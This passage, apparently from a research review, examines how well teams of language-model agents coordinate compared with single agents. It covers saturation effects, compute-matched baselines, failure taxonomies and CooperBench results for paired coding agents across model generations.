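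The gain from teamwork can also differ widely between models whose teams score about the same. Kim and colleagues rated the three newer models as equally capable, and their best teams scored 48%, 50% and 48%. But GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, while the two Gemini models scored 36% and 34%. The gain was therefore 7% of the solo score for GPT-5.2 and about 40% for the Gemini models, almost entirely because the models' solo scores differed.

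In another prominent result, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. They credit the orchestrator with catching mistakes before they reached the final answer. These figures are estimates, based on the text of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how often teams failed compared with a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Overall, independent teams completed 37.0% of tasks and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

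The amplification figures also can't show whether better models coordinate better, because Kim and colleagues calculated one figure for each kind of team and applied it to every model. Two terms in their equation allow the effects of communication to vary with a model's ability, but both were too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence against a strong trend in either direction, and it leaves the question open.

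### Helping less and failing less

Even if the saturation effect is real and teams help strong models less, we could not infer from this whether the agents' coordination has improved or worsened.

A team's gain over a single agent is the points it adds minus the points it loses to coordination failures. Suppose an older model scores 40% alone. In a team, the other agents add 18 points by catching mistakes, and coordination failures subtract 8, so the team scores 50%. A newer model scores 85% alone. It makes fewer mistakes, so its teammates can add only 5 points by catching them. Coordination failures now subtract 4, so the team scores 86%. The gain has fallen from ten points to one, even though the team loses half as many points to coordination failures as before.

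The gain can also rise when a new model's agents lose twice as much performance to coordination failures, if they divide the work more usefully. The puzzles in *The Collaboration Tax* are better suited to measuring coordination losses than most benchmarks because the second agent contributes little except its half of the information, so there is less benefit to offset the losses.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, describes another way in which a threshold could appear without any change in how agents treat each other. Suppose agents discuss a question in rounds. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, the share changes in one round by

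(1 − p)a − pb,

which is zero at p = a/(a + b). With a = 0.18 and b = 0.22, that point is 45%. A group that starts at 20% rises to 30% after one round, and a group that starts at 70% falls to 60%. Discussion helps the weak group and harms the strong one, although the agents in both are equally easy to persuade and equally easy to mislead.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the ratio of a to b to match the reported threshold, and doesn't offer the model as evidence that the threshold exists. The model still leads to a useful prediction. If agents can check a proposed answer with a reliable test, they will rarely abandon a right answer for a wrong one, so b will be small and the threshold will move towards 100%. Saturation would then depend as much on whether the team can check its work as on the strength of the language model.

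We can compare the gap across generations directly, though only roughly, using Kim and colleagues' scores for individual models. Each pair of figures gives the percentages of tasks completed by a single agent and by a centralized team.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 → 50 | 25 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 → 70 | 60 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 → 35 | 20 → 25 |
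| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 → 75 | 60 → 50 |

In both families, the newer model lost less from teamwork on SWE-bench Verified and more on Terminal-Bench. But with 20 tasks, each task is worth five points, and the margin of error on each score is typically about 20 points either way. These figures can't establish a trend, but someone could easily report one by choosing which benchmark to cite.

### Floors, ceilings and different tasks

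Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives three reasons to distrust thresholds of this kind. One is that scores can't go below zero or above 100%. Joining a team can lower the score of an agent that completes 5% of tasks alone by at most 5 points, and can raise the score of one that completes 90% by at most 10. Teams will therefore tend to help weak agents and harm strong ones even if they coordinate equally well.

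Chance strengthens this pattern. If a single agent scores too low on 20 tasks by chance, the team's gain will be too high, because the gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score. The reverse happens if the agent scores too high. Some apparent saturation would therefore appear even if the scores varied only by chance.

Converting scores to odds reduces the problem at the floor and ceiling, but it can let one model's result outweigh those of most others. On SWE-bench Verified, Kim and colleagues' centralized teams scored 1.7 points lower than single agents on average. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the same teams did slightly better than single agents when measured by the logarithm of the odds. This is because GPT-5 nano solved one task out of twenty as a single agent and seven as a team, a change in odds large enough to outweigh small losses by most of the other models.

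A second reason is that the tasks differ in more than difficulty. Single agents scored almost the same on Finance Agent (34.9%) and Terminal-Bench (34.4%), but the best teams gained 28 points on the first and less than one on the second. On the other side of the threshold, single agents did somewhat better on WorkBench than on PlanCraft, and teams gained a little on WorkBench but lost heavily on PlanCraft. How well a task can be divided among agents seems to matter more here than how well one agent does it. With only six benchmarks, someone fitting an equation can easily confuse the two effects.

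Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for a break at any particular score in results from several studies and found none. Those results included only a small part of Kim and colleagues' data, so this isn't a direct refutation, but it does suggest that 45% isn't a general constant.

### Giving the single agent the same compute

The third reason is unequal compute. Five agents that talk for three rounds make fifteen calls to the model, so comparing them with one agent that answers once mixes the effect of talking with the effect of trying more often. A fairer comparison is with self-consistency, in which the same model answers the question several times separately and the most common answer is chosen.

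The choice of baseline can change whether discussion appears to help. *Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) tested debates among five agents on fourteen combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debates were right 71.5% of the time, and a simple vote over the five answers the agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. Debate therefore looks helpful when compared with a single answer, but on average the discussion lost some of the accuracy gained by collecting five answers.

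Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many separate answers would cost as much as a debate. If K agents talk for T rounds and read each other's latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. For three agents, two rounds, a question of 400 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, r is 0.2 and the result is 7.2. A three-agent debate should therefore face a vote over eight answers, and certainly more than one.

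The team and the single agent don't always need equal resources for a fair comparison. A team's better result shows a gain only if the single-agent method used at least as many resources. But a single-agent method that does at least as well with no more resources is enough to show that the team brings no gain. The vote in Choi and colleagues' study meets this second condition automatically, because the debate had already generated the same five answers.

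*PACE* applies this reasoning to 516 team configurations from nine studies. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single answer and repeated answers. In those studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but tied with or lost to repeated answers in 53 of them. Across the eight studies with repeated answers or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not win in 74% of comparisons. In the ninth study, which compared methods at roughly similar cost, teams scored two points higher.

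These nine studies are not a fair sample of research on teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked the first five by hand, six of the nine were designed to question the value of teams, and more than a third of the configurations come from one study. Many of the comparisons also involve debates in which every agent sees the whole question. These agents don't need to pass on missing facts, so the results are weak evidence about teams like the one in the gift-card shop, where each agent knows something the others don't.

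Kim and colleagues tried to match budgets, and report about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for both teams and single agents. The match is less clear on other measures. A single agent took 7 turns on average, while a centralized team took 28. The listed settings also allow a single agent 10 steps but three workers up to 45 in total. If the teams could take more turns or steps, their losses on PlanCraft look even worse, and some of their gains elsewhere may be due less to teamwork than to the extra work allowed.

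### A large gap with a positive gain

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment that divided facts among five agents, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The agents had to choose the best of four candidates using ten criteria. All five agents could see the four criteria that favored the wrong candidate. The other six criteria favored the right one, but each agent saw only two of them.

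One copy with all ten criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Five copies that each had partial information and discussed it for three rounds chose correctly 18.2% of the time, a coordination gap of 74 points. When copies with partial information voted without talking, at about the same total cost, they were right only 1% of the time, so talking added 17 points. A paper could accurately describe the same discussion as a failure if it compared it with the fully informed copy, or as a success if it compared it with the vote.

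Even the gain may have little to do with what the agents told each other. When the messages came from unrelated questions, the agents were right 24.8% of the time, which is better than after the real discussion and about the same as random guessing. In a closer look at some of the records, agents whose four teammates all favored the wrong candidate abandoned it only 4% of the time after the real messages, compared with 63% after irrelevant ones. The real messages mainly gave the agents more reasons to agree on the wrong answer. Every agent had mentioned all the private criteria it knew in only 6% of cases.

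A smaller trial tested a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, on 50 of these questions. It answered all of them correctly when it had all the criteria and none when the criteria were divided among agents. Its solo score was higher than Llama's, but its 100-point gap was also wider. About 94% of what it wrote was private reasoning that the other agents couldn't see. Two small models can't establish a trend, but in this case better reasoning clearly didn't bring better communication.

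On ordinary exam questions, which every agent could read in full, debates among five copies of Llama were right 56.7% of the time and a vote over sixteen separate answers was right 58.1% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. But all five agents ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when five agents answered separately. Someone who uses agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled much more often by the debates, a problem that the accuracy scores don't show.

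### How the scaffold bends the trend

The apparent progress between models can depend on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate of Kim and colleagues' single agents rose thirteenfold, from 5% with GPT-5 nano to 65% with GPT-5. In centralized teams, the rate less than doubled, from 35% to 60%. Gemini models show a similar pattern across generations. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, single agents improved from 15% to 80% and independent teams from 40% to 60%. Each result correctly describes how performance grows with the model within one scaffold.

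Comparisons between models also depend on team size. Kim and colleagues tested teams of one to nine agents, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer in decentralized teams and gained little beyond five in centralized ones. Testing both models only in teams of seven would favor the older one, and testing them only in teams of three might favor the newer.

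The token budget also affects whether teams outperform single agents. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal numbers of tokens for reasoning. In *PACE*'s analysis of two of their team designs, teams were 7.7 points ahead with 100 tokens, when neither side had room to finish its reasoning, but two to four points behind with 1,000 tokens or more. A newer model that needs more tokens to reason could therefore change whether teams lead or trail at the same budget, without any change in how its agents cooperate.

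Changing the scaffold can affect a team's score more than changing the model. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), Jwalapuram and colleagues ran GPT-5 in several frameworks that automatically design agent teams. On one benchmark of 588 tasks, its scores ranged from 20.2% to 63.0%. A team that people had designed for the task, with specialized tools, scored 96.5% and cost less than most of the others. A laboratory that released a new model with a better scaffold could therefore report a large improvement in teamwork that came entirely from the scaffold.

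Using the same scaffold for every model doesn't fully solve this. Kim and colleagues used identical prompts and did not tune them for any model, so a model that suited those prompts had an advantage. An old scaffold may also include steps for problems that a new model no longer has. The best remedy is to test both models in both scaffolds. Suppose the gap is 30 points for the old model in the old scaffold and 10 points for the new model in the new one. If the old model's gap in the new scaffold is 12 points, most of the improvement came from the scaffold, whereas a gap of 28 points would mean that most of it came from the new model.

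### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out whether coordination failures have shrunk between two generations of models, an experiment needs to keep the following the same:

- **The tasks**, including their length and the number of handovers. They should be hard enough that the newer model doesn't score close to 100% alone, and there should be far more than twenty of them.
- **The information.** The single agent should have everything that the team's members have between them.
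- **The budget.** The single agent should get at least as many tokens, attempts and tools as the whole team, and as much time as it needs.
- **The scaffold**, with the same roles, prompts, channels and number of agents for both models, and then a second round in which each model gets a scaffold tuned for it.
- **The measure.** Researchers should choose it in advance and publish the solo and team scores, so that readers can calculate the others.
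- **The definition of a failure.** The same people or the same model should label the records of both generations, without knowing which is which, and count failures per handover as well as per job.

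## Derailment, ignored input and mis-delegation, one at a time

A team's overall score can improve while one kind of failure gets worse, so each failure should be compared separately across older and newer models. No published study appears to have compared all three in teams of older and newer models on the same tasks. The evidence comes from debates between agents, a single agent that diagnoses computer faults, and tests of orchestrators.

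### Corrections that change nothing

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,300 runs in which groups of agents, typically three, five or seven, answered questions about finance, medicine, ethics and general knowledge, or wrote short programs. In most of the debates, each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence and could revise its own answer. These debates ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. The agents ran on open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

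Of the groups' 3,543 wrong answers, Pitre and colleagues studied the 3,211 that came after more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, summarized each failed debate and described what went wrong, citing evidence. They then used language models to sort these descriptions into a taxonomy, in which one debate can have several labels. As a check, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. The automatic labels agreed well with their settled judgments, with an F1 score of 0.84 (1 is perfect) on the detailed labels.

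| Label | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 62.1% |
| Premature consensus | 59.6% |
| Moderator or hierarchy failure | 42.9% |
| Answer drift (changing answers without clear evidence) | 24.6% |
| Ignoring a useful correction, test result or warning | 15.4% |
| Poor information sharing | 0.9% |

The first label is broader than ignored input, because an agent may consider a correction, wrongly reject it and keep its framing. A narrower subtype, in which the agents ignored a correction or only weakly adopted it, appeared in 21.7% of failed debates. Agents disregarded a correction in between 22% and 37% of failed debates, depending on how much this subtype overlaps with the 15.4% in the table.

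Premature consensus is almost the opposite of ignored input. The agents pay attention to each other but treat agreement as evidence that they are right, and stop checking. A model trained to accept its teammates' corrections more readily could therefore ignore less input but agree too early more often.

The study directly compares models only on general-knowledge questions. On these, teams of Qwen-14B failed more often than teams of an OpenAI open-weight model, mainly because the Qwen teams' answers drifted. The study detected no difference between the two models in ignored corrections, wrong framing or premature consensus, but with only about 100 questions per configuration, it could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison is also not between an earlier and a later version of the same model.

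Group size seems to have mattered more. The figures imply that when only a minority of agents began with the right answer, groups of three ended up with it 41% of the time and groups of seven only 12%. The larger groups also contained different models, so size may not explain the whole difference. But however good the models are, a lone dissenter faces six colleagues in a group of seven and only two in a group of three.

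Giving agents access to evidence helped much more than adding more agents. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, retrieving relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Retrieval also reduced wrong framing and premature consensus. Agents may often disregard a correction because they cannot tell whether it is right.

### Failed runs and all runs

These rates are shares of failed debates, so they can rise even as a failure becomes rarer. Suppose an older model fails 80 debates out of 100 and ignores a teammate in 20 of those 80, while a newer model fails 20 and ignores a teammate in 8 of those 20. The share of failed debates with ignored input rises from 25% to 40%, although the number falls from 20 to 8 per 100 debates.

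Successful runs can contain the same failures. Pitre and colleagues labeled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91% of them. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of failed debates on a similar mix of questions. Wrong framing appeared in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones.

Part of that contrast may come from the labeling, because the model that labeled the failed debates was told that they had failed, while the model that labeled the successful ones was not told the outcome. In a separate test, Pitre and colleagues had a different model label 304 debates without being told the outcomes. The debates were paired so that one group had answered a question correctly and another had answered it incorrectly. Premature consensus appeared in the labels for 44% of the debates, at almost the same rate in correct and incorrect ones.

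Agents may agree too early in many debates, whether or not they reach a wrong answer. The two tests used slightly different definitions, and even two labeling runs with nearly identical definitions agreed on only 81% of debates. A difference of a few points between two models would therefore mean little if different judges, or judges with different information, had labeled their records.

### Losing the task

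Pitre and colleagues have no label for derailment, and it has little chance to occur in their debates, since every agent has the question and most debates stop after five rounds. The closest evidence is that in 10.4% of debates where the group switched back and forth between answers, an agent later misread the question, 1.39 times the rate in comparable debates without the switching. Unstable discussions may lead agents away from the question, but this result does not show whether stronger models are less prone to this.

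*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares three models using the Berkeley taxonomy's labels. An agent had to search alerts, logs and records of recent changes to work out why an online service had broken down. Across 35 incidents, Gemini 3 Flash found 74% of the root causes in at least two of its three runs, Kimi K2 found 29% and GPT-OSS-120B found 6%. Gemini 3 Flash also had fewer failures in most categories. For example, the judge recorded 36 cases of repeated steps for it and 86 for GPT-OSS-120B.

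This is reasonable evidence that the strongest of the three models controlled its own work better. But each run had only one agent, so there were no teammates to ignore or mislead. Jha and colleagues also give overall rates for all fourteen modes, including 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input. Those rates match the ones Cemri and colleagues published for agent teams, so they were almost certainly taken from that earlier work rather than measured on these agents.

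The same runs show again why failures should be counted in successful runs too. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs and 59% of its successful ones. It checked its result incorrectly in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones, so wrong checks are a much better sign of a failed run than repetition is.

Another measurement gives some reason to doubt that greater capability keeps agents on course. Claude Opus 4.5 and the weaker o4-mini both abandoned their stated plans more than half the time. An agent can leave its plan and still be working on the task, and doing so can be sensible when new evidence appears. But Jha and colleagues attribute the departures mainly to agents forgetting earlier steps, failing to update the plan, or deciding too soon that they had found the cause.

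The best cross-model evidence on derailment and ignored input in teams is still the Berkeley data, in which both were much less common with Qwen than with CodeLlama. We can't tell from the labels how much of that difference is due to better coordination and how much to better programming.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, reexamined Berkeley traces labeled with some form of misalignment between agents, looking for cases in which one agent acted without considering what a teammate knew, believed or intended. Of the 423 traces in their first selection, they set aside 258 because the "teammate" was a proxy that only executed code, so the problems concerned how a model used a tool. They confirmed this by reading eight of the 258 traces, so the exact share of tool-use problems is uncertain, but the label clearly covers problems with different causes.

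In a wider set of traces from MetaGPT, 28 of the 53 with GPT-4o contained a clear case of an agent failing to account for a teammate. With Claude the count was 4 of 47, with Qwen 4 of 31, and with CodeLlama none of 86. Each case also had to show what the agent should have done instead, so CodeLlama's teams may have had coordination failures that did not qualify. Even so, the absence of clear cases suggests that much of the fall after CodeLlama came from better programming.

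### Splitting and assigning the work

Mis-delegation is harder to track because none of the fourteen Berkeley modes has that name. Pitre and colleagues use a similar-sounding label, "moderator or hierarchy failure", but more than half of the debates with that label had the subtype "unstable coordination", in which the group kept changing direction. Supervisors failed to ask the right follow-up questions in 10.8% of failed debates, and the group's final answer was badly selected or combined in 6.8%.

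A different label, given to 12.2% of failed debates, covers roles or access to information that left agents without what they needed. This is closer to mis-delegation, but the researchers assigned the roles and access, so these failures provide little evidence about how well a model delegates.

Models do delegate badly in practice, as Anthropic found when vague requests led to duplicated searches. Anthropic's account covers only one system, so it can't show a trend across models, but several tests from 2026 compare orchestrators directly.

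*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models delegate when they should. It paired each of 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation, with an ideal delegation plan. In 77 of the plans the main agent does everything itself, and in the other 89 it uses helpers. The last column of the table shows how the success rate on all 166 tasks changed, in percentage points, when the model could delegate.

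| Model | Delegated when unnecessary | Did not delegate when useful | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | −21.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | +1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | −4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | +10.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | +3.6 |

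Models that delegated too often rarely missed a useful opportunity to delegate, while more cautious models missed many. These differences seem to reflect how readily each model delegates more than any general improvement. Working with other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 45 tasks it had solved alone and solved only 9 it had failed alone. Across all eight models, faulty or unchecked work passed between agents caused more than half of the changes from success to failure.

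Capability did make a difference in which jobs the models delegated. Ding and colleagues compared each model's delegated jobs with those in the ideal plan, using a single score that accounted for both missing and superfluous jobs. GLM-5.3 scored 51.1%, the highest of the eight models, and its smaller sibling GLM-5.3-Flash scored 37.0%.

The ideal plans are open to dispute, however, and departing from one is not always a mistake. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the plans and followed them, it solved about as many tasks as it did alone. On the tasks it solved, following the plans took about 13% fewer sequential steps but cost more than three times as much.

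The test conditions may also have favored some models. All of them ran in a scaffold made by Kimi's developer and at their default reasoning settings, which were medium for GPT-5.6 Sol and maximum for Kimi K3. Not all of Kimi K3's improvement came from delegation. With helpers available, it solved 26 tasks that it had failed without them, but it used no helpers on half of those tasks.

Skill at splitting a task and combining the results seems to depend more on a model's capability. In *SwarmBench* by Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), ten models directed helpers chosen from the same pool. The directing models could not use tools or answer the questions themselves, so differences in the scores came largely from how they organized the work. Across eight kinds of task, GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1. The large Qwen3.5 model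 averaged 40.6, and a much smaller Qwen3 model averaged 25.2.

A language model also judged how well the orchestrators split the work, assigned it and combined the results. Combining the results was the weakest of the three skills, especially for weaker models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only a small advantage over the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on the three kinds of task meant mainly to test delegation, averaging 29.8 to Haiku's 28.7.

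Choosing the right helper is difficult even for recent models. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let each of eleven models pass parts of a task to any of the other ten. When they knew only their peers' names, the models chose the one with the best record on the relevant skill 14.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice. The rate was 29.5% when they could look up profiles of their peers, and 20.8% when the prompt also included that information from the start.

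Average task scores did not improve with the better choices, partly because the models delegated so rarely. The figures for choosing the best helper are averages over all eleven models, so they don't show a trend with capability. Some differences between models look like dispositions. GPT-5.5, for example, chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though it delegated only 52 times.

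Developers can also have an ordinary program assign the work instead of the model. Jha and colleagues did this in a second version of the fault-finding experiment, where the program chose which part of the online service to examine next. It gave the model only the records for that part and the conclusions about neighboring parts. If a conclusion changed, the program had the model examine the neighboring parts again. The table shows the share of root causes that each model found in a majority of its runs.

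| Model | Agent in control | Agent told to follow the program's method | Program in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 2.9% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 0.0% | 94.3% |

The models could evidently do the small parts but could not manage the whole investigation, even with instructions. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 processed more than twice as much text when the program was in control, but Gemini 3 Flash processed less, so extra computing does not explain all of the improvement. The method works because online services come with a map of which parts depend on which, whereas an orchestrator given an unfamiliar task has to work out that map itself.

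### When one failure hides another

A team that derails early may never reach the point where a teammate offers a correction. Suppose a fraction d of teams derail first, and the remaining teams ignore an important message with probability i. Ignored input then appears in a fraction (1 − d) × i of all runs. If d falls from 80% to 20% and i falls from 50% to 25%, the observed rate doubles from 10% to 20%, even though teams that stay on track have become half as likely to ignore the message.

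Something similar may have happened in the Berkeley comparison. After the change from CodeLlama to Qwen, derailment disappeared from MetaGPT, but stopping too early became almost twice as common.

*ContractBench* (2026) found a comparable shift in single agents that had to use information accurately and before it expired. Phi-4 14B, a small model, gave up before either requirement applied. Mid-range models most often failed by using a wrong value, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 most often failed by using an expired one. These are shares of each model's failures, so the stronger models did not necessarily use expired values more often than the weaker ones. Progress was also uneven, since the share of failures from wrong values rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and then fell with GPT-5.2.

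One remedy is to count each failure only where it had a chance to occur, for example by dividing the number of ignored corrections by the number received. *MAADBench* (2026) instead assigns Berkeley labels by fixed rules based on error codes, which makes the labeling consistent. It also gives a separate label to any failure that follows an earlier one on the same puzzle. The separate label prevents one mistake from counting as several, but it can also hide a second, unrelated mistake.

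### The evidence for each failure

The table divides mis-delegation into four parts because the evidence on them points in different directions.

| Failure | With stronger models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Derailment | Fell sharply between two models from 2023 and 2024; unknown for current models | Weak, because the older model could barely do the tasks |
| Ignored input | Fell between the same two models; no detectable difference between two models in debates; unknown for current models | Weak |
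| Mis-delegation: splitting the task badly or combining the results badly | Generally falls | Moderate: ten models directed the same pool of helpers, but in only one scaffold |
| Mis-delegation: delegating at the wrong time | No consistent direction | Moderate: eight recent models, but the ideal plans are disputable |
| Mis-delegation: choosing the wrong agent | Unknown | Only averages over eleven models |
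| Mis-delegation: leaving out information that an agent needs | Unknown | No cross-model data |

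## Two coding agents on one codebase, across model generations

Researchers have measured teamwork in coding more often than in most other kinds of work, so we can follow one type of job through successive models. In the simplest version of that job, two agents each add a feature to the same program. The models tested range from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, to models from 2026, but the team setups also changed.

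### Two features, two workspaces

The series begins with *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026), which is built from 199 small features for 12 open-source libraries, with tests for each feature. A typical feature changes about 50 lines in one or two files. Each of the 652 tasks pairs two features of the same library. The researchers showed that the paired features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes all the tests. But in 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions conflict, so they can't simply be pasted together.

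Each agent gets the description of one feature and its own copy of the code. It can't see the other agent's copy or the other feature's description. The agents can send each other messages, which appear in the recipient's context at its next step. Each agent can take up to 100 actions. The prompt includes a warning that software will merge their work and a request that they agree on who edits which lines.

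The software first tries an ordinary merge. If the result fails the tests, it keeps both agents' lines wherever they clash, and then uses a small language model trained to settle trivial clashes, such as different indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Points lost | Share of solo successes lost |
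|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 8 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 2 | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the two strongest models reach about 25% together, roughly half their solo rate. They call this loss the curse of coordination.

Qwen3-30B solved only 41 tasks alone, so its gap could be small even if its agents coordinated badly. Those tasks were probably also among the easiest, where two agents can make the most mistakes and still succeed. MiniMax-M2 solved many more tasks alone than either Qwen model but lost the largest share of its successes when two agents worked together.

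Khatua and colleagues also ranked the tasks by how many of the five models failed them alone. The gap between solo and paired success was largest on tasks of middling difficulty. They suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination on easy tasks, while on harder ones coding and coordination compete for it. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a pair can't do worse than a single agent on a task that no model solved alone. So a newer model might show a smaller gap just because the middling tasks have become easy for it, even if it coordinates no better.

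In a small test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent also meant an extra feature, some of the drop would have happened without any coordination failure, because more features had to work at once.

### A warning and the reply to it

In one failed task, two agents were adding text patterns to the same file. The first agent's pattern recognized GUIDs, identifiers that in this case had to include curly braces. The second agent's pattern recognized SHA-256 hashes, digital fingerprints of files. Both patterns belonged under a new section header.

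In a message that began "WAIT Agent 10!", the first agent warned that the two copies would conflict if the second agent added the header and the GUID pattern to its own copy. The second agent answered that it would add the complete section, including the header, the GUID pattern and its own hash pattern. Its version of the GUID pattern lacked the braces. The merge kept that version, and the GUID tests failed.

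The reply listed the items in the warning, so the message had clearly arrived, and this is a case of ignored input. Ignoring the warning was also unnecessary, since the second agent could have finished its own feature without changing the GUID pattern.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed conversations by hand to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% communication broke down, for example because a question got no answer. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible with strangers, but an agent that can't open its teammate's files has to rely on what the teammate says is in them.

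### Agreeing on lines but not on values

Letting paired agents send messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but did not improve results overall. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of the tasks with or without messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs solved 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without.

One reason is that the agents mostly discussed where to edit. In a task from Jinja, a tool that fills in web page templates, each agent had to add an option to a function that groups items. The first agent's option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" counted as the same group, and the second agent's reversed the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, and agreed on which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options in its own copy. But it reported that the first option defaulted to "true", when the correct default was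 "false". Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, even though the first had stated the correct default earlier, and the task failed.

The benchmark also understates the benefit of messages because its later merge steps repair many of the clashes that messages would prevent. With only the ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%, but the advantage disappeared after the later steps. The same messages would have helped in a workplace without such repairs.

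The conflict rate was 29% when an agent stated a plan in its first message, compared with 52% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also asked fewer questions relative to the number of plans they stated. Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a sign of trouble. Agents that are already confused have more to ask about, so this is consistent with *The Collaboration Tax*, where requiring a question helped pairs solve puzzles.

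### The same tasks with GPT-5.5

The benchmark's developers first reran it with a newer model in May 2026, on 50 of the pairs. According to ProKil (2026), a member of the project, the rerun used GPT-5.5 in the coding program Codex, with one run per setup. CooperBench reports how many pairs each setup solved.

| Setup | Pairs solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 13 |
| One agent, both features | 24 |
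| Two agents sharing code through Git | 28 |
| A lead and a member, with a task list and a shared scratchpad | 31 |
| The same team without the scratchpad | 15 |
| The same team without the task list | 20 |
| The same team without formal request-and-reply commands | 35 |

Git is the standard program for sharing and merging code. In the lead-and-member teams, each agent implemented one feature, and the lead then combined the features and tested the result. The agents passed code to each other through the scratchpad.

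When the agents could only exchange messages, GPT-5.5 lost 46% of its solo successes, about the same as GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the sample and the coding program differed. Once the agents could exchange code, the loss disappeared in this sample. That fits the idea that agents ignore each other's claims partly because they can't check them.

On the full benchmark, which gives a more reliable estimate, CooperBench (2026) found that one GPT-5.5 agent solved 56% of the pairs, two agents sharing code through Git solved 51%, and a lead and a member solved 61%. Sharing code therefore removed most of the loss, and making one agent responsible for the combined result turned the remaining five-point loss into a five-point gain. This took extra time, since the lead typically worked for another two minutes after the member finished. Extra computing may also explain part of the gain, because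 the test did not give the single agent a matching budget.

The 50-pair results are much noisier than the table suggests. On the same subset, the later report lists 27 successes for the single agent and 25 for the Git pair, which reverses their order. The results also depend on the coding program. With Codex, the Git pair scored 56% and the single agent 51%, but with mini-SWE-agent, the pair scored 42% and the single agent 56%. CooperBench (2026) puts the variation between runs at about seven points either way, so only the mini-SWE-agent difference clearly exceeds it. Someone who tested GPT-5.5 in only one of these programs could have concluded that its coordination gap had vanished, or that it was still large.

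CooperBench also divides the work in an unusually awkward way. In 91% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the two features change almost entirely the same files, and they share at least some files in every task. A sensible orchestrator would probably give both features to one agent. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents cope with a bad split, and its results are weaker evidence about teams that can choose how to divide the work.

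### Taking turns

CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested whether the trouble comes from having two agents or from having them work at the same time. It examined 28 pairs for features that a single GPT-5.5 agent got working but a team broke. This happened in 7 pairs when the agents worked in parallel and software merged the results, and in none when the second agent started from the first agent's finished code.

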